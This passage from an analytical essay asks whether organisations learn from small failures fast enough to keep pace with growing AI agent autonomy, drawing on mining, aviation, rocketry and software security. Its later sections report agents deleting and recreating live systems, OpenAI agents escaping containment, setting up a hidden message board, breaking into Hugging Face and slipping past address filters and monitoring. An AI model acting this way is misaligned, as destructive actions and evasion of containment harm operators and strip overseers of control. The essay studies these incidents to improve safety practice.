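Small failures became useful in all four cases, but usually after someone had built an organisation to collect and act on them. Hartford's inspectors recorded defects, NASA collected reports of pilots' mistakes, and INPO acted when operators slept on duty. In aviation and nuclear power, that organisation was created only after a major accident. This counts against the hope that mishaps will prevent the first catastrophic accident with AI agents. Three Mile Island is the most encouraging precedent because it was very expensive but killed nobody.

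These cases are also famous because they went well. Offshore drilling had many small accidents too. Companies lost control of wells 79 times in the US part of the Gulf of Mexico between 1996 and 2009, according to the National Commission. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig lost control of another, and the explosion killed 11 workers and caused the largest oil spill in US waters. The industry's main standard-setter was also its main lobbyist and had resisted stricter rules. Offshore workers in US waters were dying at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places.

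Oil companies learned too narrow a lesson from the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989. The industry and Congress made tankers safer but did little about the risks of deepwater drilling. Software is another counterexample, since much of it remains insecure after decades of losses. To find out how often small accidents lead to safer practice, a researcher would have to choose technologies by their early accident records, before looking at what happened later.

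### Which conditions AI agents meet

In each case where accidents led to better safety practice, the people who could make the technology safer eventually had a strong reason to do so. Airlines needed passengers, nuclear companies needed public consent, and anaesthetists needed affordable insurance. Steamboat owners had less reason to act until the government forced them. Developers of AI agents have a strong reason only for some failures. A break-in that makes headlines can cost a developer a great deal, but contracts and the economic loss rule shield it from most of the cost of an ordinary mishap.

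People outside the organisation where a failure happened also studied it and shared what they learned. METR and Redwood Research did this for the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody routinely does it when an agent deletes a database or makes a mistaken payment, and the anonymous database that Trout and colleagues want at NIST is still a proposal.

Someone also had the power to require fixes. Steamboat inspectors could order changes, the nuclear regulator could close a plant, and insurers could charge careless doctors more. No regulator licenses AI agents in this way. Insurers could eventually play a similar role, but so far many have excluded the risk from their coverage.

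Mutual inspection looks feasible in one respect, because three developers supply the models behind most deployments and their chief executives could easily meet. But AI developers compete directly, whereas US electricity companies in 1979 mostly served separate areas and lost no customers by helping one another. An inspector on loan from a rival developer might learn how to build a better model. The commission noted that oil companies had similar worries about trade secrets.

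The successful fixes were also easy to check. A test could show whether a boiler held pressure, and an oximeter gave a numerical reading. For AI agents, deployers can easily test fixes outside the model, such as a permission limit or a deletion delay. It is much harder to check whether a developer has stopped a model from habitually guessing.

Finally, these technologies changed slowly enough for old lessons to stay useful. The steamboat engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, so the inspectors of 1852 were testing a familiar design. A developer can distribute a repaired AI model far faster than steamboat owners could replace their boilers, but can introduce new faults just as quickly. Anaesthesia claims usually took about five years to reach the database, and an AI agent would have changed models many times in that period.

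## Why software stayed insecure despite decades of losses

Much software is still insecure, even though the industry has had decades of expensive failures to learn from and a company can send a fix to millions of customers in an hour. This is the strongest precedent against the idea that losses push companies into safe habits. It is also a close one, because AI agents are software and are sold under similar contracts.

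### Why secure software didn't pay

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed bad incentives at least as much as bad technology. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries spent more on security than American banks but suffered much more fraud. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), suggest that British bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. The losses eventually corrected this, but only after what Anderson calls epidemics of fraud.

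Buyers also can't tell secure software from insecure software. Anderson compares this to the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000, so the owners of good cars won't sell, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a company that spends more on security can't charge more for it. Anderson and Moore add that the company itself often doesn't know how secure its product is.

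Anderson found that independent certificates could make the problem worse, even though they should help. Under one international scheme, the seller chose and paid the evaluator, so sellers looked for the one who would be least strict with their product.

Being first to market often earns a company more than being secure. People want the software that everyone else uses, and switching later is expensive, so an early lead can decide who wins the market. Anderson therefore thought it perfectly rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Imagine a company with a 50% chance of winning a $1 billion market if it releases its product now, and a 30% chance if it spends six months on security first. The delay costs it $200 million on average. If the extra security would prevent $300 million in customer losses, but the company would bear only a tenth of those losses,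 the work would save the company just $30 million, so it releases the product now.

A new platform must also attract outside developers, and security checks make their work harder. Anderson and Moore say that companies therefore tend to neglect security while building a market position and add a great deal later, partly to lock customers in.

Even a company that wants to be secure depends on its least careful people, because an agent can do damage with one badly stored token, as PocketOS's did. If 100 employees each have an independent 99% chance of storing their passwords safely, the chance that all of them do is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

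### What the rising counts show

Security researchers list each publicly known software flaw in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The catalogue grew by roughly 40,000 flaws in 2024 and 48,185 in 2025, according to the security company Trend Micro (2026). Abdullahi (2026) reports that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

These figures don't show that software is getting worse. The number of flaws reported in a year is roughly

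$$V = K \times d \times f,$$

where $K$ is the amount of code, $d$ is the number of flaws per line and $f$ is the share of flaws that someone finds and reports. If the amount of code grows by 20%, flaws per line fall by 10% and researchers find twice as large a share, the count more than doubles even though each line is safer.

There is good evidence that $f$ has risen. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) attributed almost all of the unexpected growth up to April to two organisations that had greatly expanded their reporting. A specialist at the security firm VulnCheck says AI-assisted research now accounts for most of the increase, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). Trend Micro notes that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved.

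The number of flaws that attackers use is a better guide to danger. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google observed attacks on 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Google saw attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, while VulnCheck's figure is about 1.4%, so the two companies evidently count differently. VulnCheck also found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

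Loss figures are even harder to interpret. In 2024, Americans told the FBI they had lost $16.6 billion to internet crime, a third more than the year before. But most of this came from fraud, such as fake investments, and better software would have prevented only some of it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

One of the most expensive software failures involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file telling its security program, Falcon, what to look for. The file referred to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon had only 20, so it tried to read the 21st from memory outside its list and crashed. Because Falcon ran in the core of Windows to spot intruders, the whole computer crashed with it.

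CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, at an estimated cost of $5.4 billion to the companies affected, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and says it lost more than $500 million. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's old computer systems and say the airline refused offers of help. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

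Delta's contract with CrowdStrike limits each side's liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects these terms to cap any damages in the single-digit millions of dollars, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Even $9 million would be 1.8% of Delta's claimed loss, far below the 31% share at which the tool maker in the earlier example would buy the approval step.

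In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass. The trespass claim rests on Delta's allegation that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. The judge wasn't persuaded by Delta's general arguments against applying the economic loss rule. She hasn't decided whether CrowdStrike owes anything, but Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence, so Delta might recover much more than the cap if it proves that claim.

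Other people who sued have done worse, according to two CrowdStrike filings, *Commitments and Contingencies* and its quarterly report for April 2026:

| Who sued CrowdStrike | Result |
|---|---|
| Delta | Two claims continue; the sides were still gathering evidence in spring 2026 |
| Airline passengers | A judge dismissed the case in June 2025; they lost their appeal in May 2026 |
| Shareholders, for misleading statements | A judge dismissed the case in January 2026; nobody appealed |
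| Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Courts dismissed the cases in March and April 2026 |

The passengers lost because the federal airline deregulation law blocks state-law claims about airline services, even claims against an airline's software supplier, as CrowdStrike (2025) explained after the first ruling. They had no contract with CrowdStrike, and the court never decided whether the company had been careless.

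According to the same filings, CrowdStrike's expenses from the outage and related matters were about $196 million up to April 2026, after insurance. That is under 4% of the estimated damage. The figure includes legal fees but not the packages CrowdStrike offered customers to keep their business, so the true share is somewhat higher. Customers' own insurance covered part of the rest. United, for example, says seven insurers paid its claim and one refused, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

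Investors reacted much more strongly than the courts, but the pressure on CrowdStrike was short-lived. Its shares fell 32% in 11 days, erasing $25 billion of market value, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). That is more than four times the estimated damage to customers, so for a few weeks shareholders had a strong reason to want safer updates. But Delta was still using Falcon after the May 2025 ruling, and CrowdStrike's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 28% higher than a year earlier, according to TNOnline's *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa*.

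CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they arrive, but not every company learned from its mistake. In November 2025, 16 months after the CrowdStrike outage, Cloudflare, which manages web traffic, spread an oversized configuration file across its own network and disrupted websites around the world. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* notes the similarity between the two outages.

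### Where software became safer

Microsoft is the best example of a company that changed after repeated losses, though its customers bore most of them. In 2001 two worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, spread through flaws in its products. In January 2002 Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while its programmers took security training and searched the code for flaws. By Microsoft's own count, Windows Server 2003 had fewer than half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000 over the same period after release. In 2004 Microsoft made a fixed set of security checks compulsory for most of its products.

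Microsoft's case gives some support to the view that losses bring fixes, since its licences protected it from most of its customers' losses and it acted anyway. But Microsoft already dominated its market by then, so the case also fits Anderson and Moore's prediction that vendors improve security late, once they are dominant. The improvement also didn't last throughout the company. In 2023 hackers linked to China read senior US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service, and a government review board concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate.

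A fix protects only the customers who install it. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers within about ten minutes, although Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. Automatic updates largely solve this problem, but they also let a faulty or malicious update reach every customer at once. In 2017 attackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, and a former White House adviser put the damage at about $10 billion.

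Suppose an old flaw gives each of a million customers a 2% chance per year of losing $10,000, for expected losses of $200 million a year. Automatic updates cut this to $50 million but add a 1% chance per year of a faulty update that does $5 billion of damage. Expected losses fall by half, to $100 million, and most years are much better than before, but a year with a faulty update is about 25 times as bad as a typical year used to be.

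The clearest measured improvement is in Android, Google's phone software. Much of Android was written in C and C++, languages in which a programmer's mistake can make a program read or write the wrong part of memory. Attackers have exploited such mistakes since at least 1988. Rust, a newer language, rejects most of them before the program can run. From about 2019, Google wrote more of its new Android code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and left most of the old code in place.

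Google reports that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and below 20% in 2025. The number of memory flaws also dropped, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. Over the same period, researchers were reporting more flaws in software generally. Part of the decline also came from old code, where flaws become rarer as people find and fix them. Anderson and Moore describe a similar decline over six years in the unchanged core of an open-source operating system.

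Rust also saved Google work. The company says that Rust changes spent less time in review and that it had to withdraw them much less often. This case shows that companies will adopt a safer method when it also saves them work, but persuading them to accept a slower one is harder. Even so, adoption came more than 30 years after the first major attack. Rust doesn't prevent every failure either, since the Cloudflare program that crashed in 2025 was written in it.

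### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act changes

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires security by law instead of relying on the market to reward it. The Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, products must have no known exploitable flaws when sold and must have secure default settings. Manufacturers must also provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. A company that breaks the main rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company of CrowdStrike's current size, the maximum fine would be about $150 million.

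The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on sale. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix being available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the fuller notice. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also tell affected users.

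The Act addresses two of the problems Anderson identified. A company gains less by releasing an insecure product early if its rivals have to meet the same standard. It can also be fined for insecurity even when its contracts protect it from customers' claims, although the fines don't compensate anyone. The Act does less for buyers who can't judge quality, because most manufacturers will assess their own products. It is too early to know whether these measures work.

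It is unclear how the Act applies to AI agents. It probably covers coding tools that people install, such as Cursor, but it generally excludes services that run entirely in the cloud. The rule on exploited flaws wouldn't apply when an agent deletes a database by mistake, because there was no attack. The deletion might still be a severe incident, because that definition includes events that could have damaged a product's ability to protect important data. If regulators read the definition broadly, tool makers would have to report some near misses.

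### How AI agents differ

The incentives Anderson described apply almost unchanged to AI agents. Contracts shield makers from most losses, buyers can't compare failure rates, and companies are racing to become the platform that everyone else connects to. But most insecure software does harm only when someone attacks it, so a flaw may cost nobody anything for years. An agent can do harm in ordinary use, so its faults start to cost its deployer money soon after it begins work, and its maker has no criminal to blame.

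Accidents are easier to reduce than attacks, too. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours, 10,000 times as long, will find about 10,000 bugs but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which are ten times too high for those hours.)

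In accidents, the most common faults cause most of the damage. If an agent has 100 faults that cause 1,000 mishaps a year, and the ten most common cause 900 of them, fixing those ten prevents 90% of the mishaps. An attacker could still use any of the other 90 faults, and one of them might also cause a catastrophic accident.

Some agent failures fall between an accident and an attack. When its login failed, PocketOS's agent looked for another way in, and OpenAI's agents did the same on a much larger scale at Hugging Face. An agent that keeps trying to get around an obstacle will tend to find the weakest point, as an attacker would, even if nobody intends any harm. Fixing the ten most common faults therefore helps much less with these failures than with ordinary accidents, and the poor record of software security is a better guide to them than the falling accident rates of aircraft.

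## Whether organisations learn faster than autonomy grows

Software companies took decades to adopt habits that made their products safer, and AI agents are changing much faster than most software did. A company could learn from every mishap and still lose more each year if people trusted its agents with more work before each lesson took effect. Nobody has measured how fast companies learn from agent failures, but researchers have studied how fast organisations learn from failures in rocket launches, coal mines and airlines.

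### How long lessons lasted in older industries

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, using data on more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed were less likely to fail later, and they learned much less from their past successes. After a year, an organisation kept 89% of what it had learned from failures but only 34% of what it had learned from successes. At those rates, the benefit of a failure would halve in about six years, and the benefit of a success in less than eight months. The study may overstate how much organisations learn from failure, because an organisation that gave up after losing a rocket had no later launches to count.

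A failed launch is expensive and obvious, but Madsen and Desai found that organisations learned little from near misses and small failures. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA barely investigated. A few months later, foam fatally damaged Columbia, and investigators recommended 29 changes. Desai gave this example in *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) and advised managers to study small failures instead of waiting for large ones.

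Madsen had earlier studied US coal mines in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, using records of 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 mines from 1983 to 2006. His university, BYU, reported these results:

| Event | Change in the chance of a fatal accident | How long the change lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | Down about 85% | Two years, then fading to nothing after about five |
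| Minor accident at the same mine | Down 7% | One year |
| Fatal accident at another US mine | Down 2.5–3% | Strongest after three or four years, then fading |

The 85% figure probably rests on few accidents. Madsen says that a given mine has a fatal accident only about once in 250 years. If the mines in the top row were otherwise typical, they would have had another seven or eight fatal accidents in the following two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Mines with fatal accidents are probably larger than average, so the true numbers would be higher, but repeat accidents would still be rare.

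*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found less learning between 2000 and 2014. After a death at an underground mine, accidents that caused neither death nor permanent disability fell by 14%, but severe ones did not change significantly. Disasters, meaning accidents that killed at least five people, had a much larger effect on other mines in the same state. In the second year after a disaster, the death rate at those mines fell by 83%, and they produced 11% less coal per hour worked. The researchers estimate that the lost output cost more than twice what the extra safety was worth. The 83% is a rough estimate because only five mines had disasters between 2000 and 2014.

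These studies give little reason to hope that minor failures will prevent catastrophic ones. Deaths and lost rockets sometimes changed behaviour a great deal, but minor accidents did little, and even the lesson of a death could fade within five years. Madsen suggests that lessons fade partly because of staff turnover, which was 37% a year in mining. If departures were random, only about a tenth of a mine's workers would still be there after five years. AI companies can retain a lesson better by building it into software, such as a monitor that runs automatically, as long as nobody switches it off.

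Organisations also learn more from some failures than from others. Haunschild and Sullivan, in *Learning From Complexity*, studied US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and found that accident rates fell more when an airline's earlier errors had varied causes. They think this variety made airlines search more thoroughly for causes instead of settling for a simple explanation such as blaming the pilot.

### How fast agents are taking on more

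Trout and colleagues noted that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. Researchers usually measure this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and finding the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software and have a clear right answer, unlike much office work. An agent that succeeds half the time is far from reliable. Once an agent can finish nearly everything in the set, the test can't measure how much more it could do.

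The damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions, not on task length alone. PocketOS's agent did its damage with one command, while an agent could spend a week writing reports on an isolated computer and harm nobody. Task length matters mainly because people are less likely to check each step of a long task.

Trout and colleagues put growth in the use of advanced AI at about 350% a year, which implies a doubling about every five and a half months. This doesn't measure the number of agents or how many of them could delete a database or move money. A survey of the permissions deployers give their agents would be a better guide to the danger than either figure.

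### Comparing the two speeds

Exposure here means the total value that agents could damage through their work. If exposure doubles every $D$ months and the failure rate halves every $L$ months, then after $t$ months expected losses have changed by a factor of

$$2^{t/D - t/L}.$$

If exposure doubles every four months ($D = 4$), it grows eightfold in a year. If the failure rate halves every six months ($L = 6$), it falls to a quarter over the same year, so losses double. If it halves every three months ($L = 3$), it falls to a sixteenth and losses halve. Losses stay level only if $L = D$.

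Nobody knows $L$ for AI agents. The 80% fall in public incidents per use over two years gives a very rough estimate of a halving about every ten months, which is too slow to keep up with the growth in use. But the share of incidents that became public may have changed, and the counts give a lost file the same weight as a lost company.

The formula also implies that a single lesson offsets growth only briefly. If exposure doubles every four months, its growth would cancel an 85% reduction in the failure rate in about 11 months, and the 7% reduction that followed a minor mine accident in less than two weeks. A company would need about ten lessons of that smaller size every four months, each cutting the failure rate further, just to keep its losses level.

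Organisations might be able to learn faster than AI agents gain autonomy. As more people use agents, there are more mishaps to learn from, and one fix can reach every customer.

### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the outage described it to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China. Employees said an earlier outage had involved another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer. Amazon says that outage didn't affect a service that customers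 use.

Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It says the December outage was "user error", because an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave the tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that neither engineer needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

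The two accounts are compatible. The agent had too much access, and it used that access to do something drastic, as PocketOS's agent did four months later. Although "user error" sounds like blaming an individual, AWS also changed its procedures, making peer review compulsory for access to live systems and giving staff more training. Peer review is a real precaution that takes up engineers' time, but AWS introduced it only after the second outage. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

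AWS was also encouraging its engineers to use AI more. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* a goal of having 80% of developers use AI for coding at least once a week. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November 2026 Amazon had changed its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use.

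Amazon wasn't necessarily using fewer agents, though. Goldberg (2026) says in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of a new product that imitates AWS on a developer's computer. The number of agents is a poor measure of exposure, because thousands of agents writing such a program may put less at risk than one agent with access to a live system.

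Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. It could support this by publishing how often changes to live systems cause outages, with and without AI.

### OpenAI's repairs and the failures that followed

The Hugging Face break-in followed several smaller failures inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
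|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent in training reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team notices unauthorised internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage of a shared internal service |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and starts repairs |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
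| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |

This is the best-documented case of a small agent failure that could have prevented a larger one but didn't. OpenAI repaired the service within days, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The agents were back online the day the repair was complete. OpenAI now says it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

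Part of the problem was that OpenAI hadn't applied what it already knew. It ran the July tests without the protective software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and later found that these could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during such tests more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim is somewhat flattering, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

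OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the response brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. Its new monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work they check. If they raise the most serious type of alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after it had met the new requirements.

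On 20 September, ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, another research model got onto the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model had found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training again.

Reports differ on when the second pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause would have begun on the day of the escape. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) says OpenAI decided to pause hours after a disclosure on 25 September. OpenAI may have stopped the affected run first and the rest later.

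That disclosure concerned OpenAI agents that had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Because these incidents happened during the summer, they are better evidence of how late OpenAI discovered some failures than of whether its August repairs worked.

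Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further flaws, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

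OpenAI was still restricting its work in mid-November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that training its most advanced models without live internet access is the responsible approach. The company was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards. OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use.

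The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If exposure doubles every four months, a 25-day delay in growth leaves it about 13% lower than it would have been. But OpenAI paused training and some internal use, while customers could keep using its existing agents. The pauses therefore gave OpenAI time to make repairs, but did much less to slow the growth in exposure.

### What Anthropic learned from OpenAI

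One developer can learn from another. Within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had searched its own test records and published an account of its three break-ins. In the mines Madsen studied, a fatal accident elsewhere made only a few percentage points of difference. Anthropic reacted much more strongly, perhaps because it was running similar tests and had records to search.

Still, Anthropic took at least 82 days to notice the earliest of them. Exposure that doubles every four months would grow by about 60% in that time, so a fast repair helps little if the company takes months to notice the failure.

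### Whether the September escape was the same failure

OpenAI's record gives some reason to hope that organisations can learn fast enough. It put heavy resources into repairs, and September went much better than July. In July, its security alert came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. In September, it apparently stopped the affected training the same day, and described the model's internet access as limited. However, a model got past its restrictions only 23 days after the large training run restarted, and OpenAI's own tests then found more ways to get past them.

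Their disagreement depends partly on what counts as the same failure. In July the agents got out through a service for installing software, and in September a model used a gap in address filtering. OpenAI fixed the July failure, so September's was a new one if you classify failures by route, but a repeat if you classify them by behaviour, because a model again sought access it wasn't supposed to have. If agents keep looking for new routes, closing them one after another will bring the failure rate down slowly.

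To settle this, developers would have to record every attempt by an agent to get past its restrictions, the route it used, the date of any repair and the number of tasks that agents ran with similar access. Imagine that agents made 40 such attempts during 10 million tasks in the month before a repair. If the number of tasks doubles every four months, they'll run about 28 million a month six months later. The later count of attempts would then show which speed was greater:

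| Attempts per month, six months later | Attempts per million tasks (4 before the repair) | Implied $L$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.8 | 12 months | Use grows faster than the company learns |
| 40 | 1.4 | 4 months | The speeds are equal |
| 20 | 0.7 | 2.4 months | The company learns faster than use grows |

In the top row, each task has become safer even though the number of attempts has doubled. The same may have happened at OpenAI between July and September, but two publicised escapes are far too few to tell.

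Researchers should count failed attempts as well as escapes. They should also run the same monitor over the records from both months, because a better monitor would find more attempts even if the agents hadn't changed. If attempts by known routes disappeared while attempts by new routes stayed as common per task, that would suggest the company was repairing its barriers without changing its agents. The records would need to cover several years, because a two-year study of Madsen's mines would have missed how completely the lesson faded.
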